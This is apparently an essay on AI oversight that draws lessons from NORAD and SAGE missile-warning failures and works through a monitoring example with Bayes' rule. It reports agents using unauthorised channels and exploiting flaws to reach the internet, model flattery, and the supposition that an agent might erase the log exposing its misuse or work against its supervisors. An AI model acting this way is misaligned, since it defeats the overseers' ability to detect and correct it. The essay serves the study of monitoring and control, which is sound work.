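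Both governments kept their missile warning computers because nobody can watch for missiles without machines, whereas the Pentagon could close a SAGE center and give its sector to a neighbour. Most uses of frontier AI are closer to SAGE, because customers can return to an older model or switch to a competitor's. Computer security can be an exception, because restricting a model can deprive defenders of a tool they need. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to defend itself in July, because the American government had made both companies limit their models' security abilities. It used Chinese models instead.

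NORAD reproduced and repaired the fault of June 1980, but it never reproduced the failure of November 1979. AI developers more often face failures like the one in November, because a model can answer the same question differently each time and there is rarely a single faulty part to replace. OpenAI dealt with GPT-4o's flattery by restoring an older version, and Anthropic dealt with the Amazon technique by adding a classifier. Both remedies helped, but neither corrected the model itself. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues add that many risks of frontier models may become apparent only after release, and they recommend a system for reporting harmful events, similar to the reporting systems in healthcare and transport.

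Trying to reproduce a fault can also be dangerous. When NORAD tried on 6 June, SAC's crews ran to their aircraft again. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that companies had run tests like OpenAI's for years, but that models had become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

### Fixed programs and models that act

Warning computers followed programs that people had written and pursued no goals of their own. When the chip failed at NORAD, the computer did not try to get around the technicians. A frontier model learns its behaviour from data and applies it to situations that nobody has tested. When run as an agent, it can also take thousands of steps by itself. OpenAI says that during the July break-in its models communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited flaws in shared systems to reach the internet. The Foundation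 for American Innovation quotes one agent's message: "We are stuck. Perhaps answer online?"

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, takes this objection furthest. Ordinary computer security assumes that defenders know which tools they can trust and that most attackers have limited resources. Neither assumption would hold if an AI system were far more capable than its supervisors and working against them. The reply compares relying on ordinary security in that situation to using an encrypted web connection to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Rendall and colleagues also treat losing control to AI agents as a new danger, unlike the familiar ones of falling behind a rival or starting a war.

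Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system would need to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone gave it important ones. They see deception by models as an engineering problem that developers already test for and can study by examining a model's internal workings. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) replies that AI is far more unknowable than electricity and the other technologies Narayanan and Kapoor call normal. The AI Futures Project doubts that everyone will wait for AI to prove itself, and thinks the least cautious users determine how fast it spreads. It cites the chatbot Grok, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Grok's owner briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people kept relying on it.

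The objection is right about the machines, but most of the Cold War lessons concern the safeguards around them. Officers in 1980 could not see inside NORAD's computers either, but they had a second source of data and could reverse their first response. Both safeguards would help with an AI model, although it is harder to keep the second source independent. A faulty chip at NORAD could not change the satellites' own reports, whereas an agent might alter the log that would expose its actions, so the developer has to keep that log where the agent cannot change it. OpenAI was not monitoring the tests involved in the July break-in, so the break-in is not evidence that monitoring fails against such agents.

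The officers' record of rejecting false alarms is weak evidence of how well people would judge a model that could generate arguments for its conclusions. The officers were judging numbers on a display, and other instruments often contradicted those numbers.

### One customer or a market

The American government both owned and used SAGE, so McNamara could close a direction center without losing income or worrying about a competitor. An AI developer that withdraws a model may lose users to another company. Air Force generals complained about the closures much as ChatGPT subscribers complained about losing GPT-4o, but OpenAI wanted to keep its subscribers, and McNamara had no such commercial reason to satisfy the generals.

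Barkett and colleagues think competition encourages companies to see safety work as an obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor think the market can also reward safety, because a business has little use for AI that makes too many mistakes. In their example of self-driving cars, Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive and was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But these are only a few companies, and Cruise fell behind partly because it lost its licence, so the example supports the case for regulation at least as well as the case for the market. Narayanan and Kapoor also give the counterexample of social media companies, which had less reason to worry about safety because it is so hard to prove that their products caused a particular harm.

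The warning systems had a single customer, the military, but that did not make them safe. The military refused NORAD a separate test computer and made it use unsuitable machines, and SAGE kept its vacuum tubes for 25 years. A market replaces old products much faster, so AI companies will probably retire models often because of cost and the arrival of something better, the same ordinary reasons that SAGE closed. SAGE is less useful for predicting whether a company will suspend a popular model that may be dangerous, because the Air Force had no sales to protect.

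### An ambiguous alert

Suppose a company runs an agent that maintains software for business customers. A monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning raises an alert because the agent has found a password and may be planning to use it, though it may only be noting a security flaw. The company can let the agent continue, pause this one session, or suspend the agent for every customer.

In an invented example, one session in 10,000 involves real misuse. A monitor detects 90 per cent of these sessions and gives a false alert in 1 per cent of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, an alert has about a 0.9 per cent chance of being real.

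Pausing one session costs $1,000, while real misuse in that session would cost $1 million. Suspending the agent for all customers costs $2 million. If the misuse is real, the copies working for other customers have the same fault and would cause another $50 million in damage. Staff can also check a network log, which shows an attempt to log in with the password in 95 per cent of real cases and 2 per cent of false ones.

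| What staff know | Chance that the alert is real | Expected loss if this session continues | Expected loss if the other sessions continue | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the alert | 0.9% | $8,900 | $450,000 | Pause this session |
| The log shows a login attempt | 30% | $300,000 | $15 million | Suspend the agent for everyone |
| The log shows no attempt, and the agent could not have changed it | 0.05% | $460 | $23,000 | Resume |
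| The log shows no attempt, but a misbehaving agent would erase the entry half the time | 0.5% | $4,800 | $240,000 | Keep this session paused |

The company should pause the session before it investigates, much as SAC started its bombers' engines before it knew whether a warning was real. An agent that takes one action every 22 seconds would take about 80 more if it were left running during a half-hour check. Suspending the agent for all customers based only on the alert would cost more than it saved, unless the possible damage to other customers exceeded about $225 million.

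The last two rows differ only in whether the agent can change the log. If it can, a clean log is not enough to justify resuming the session. Asking a second copy of the same model to review the alert might not help much either, because it could make the same mistake as the first.

With 1,000 sessions a month, the company would get about ten false alerts a month and one real alert a year. After months of false alerts, a busy manager might start resuming sessions without reading the log, the kind of drift Barkett and colleagues describe. They recommend giving people who are not responsible for shipping a release the authority to halt it, and requiring evidence of safety before each further step. Here, someone outside the product team would decide whether to suspend the agent, using criteria the company wrote down beforehand.

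If the company suspends the agent, its engineers should try to reproduce the behaviour on an isolated copy, which NORAD could not do in June 1980. If they succeed, they can test a repair. If they fail, the company can give customers an older model that lacks some features, which is roughly what NORAD did when it switched to its backup computer. It can keep the agent suspended until there is evidence that it is safe.
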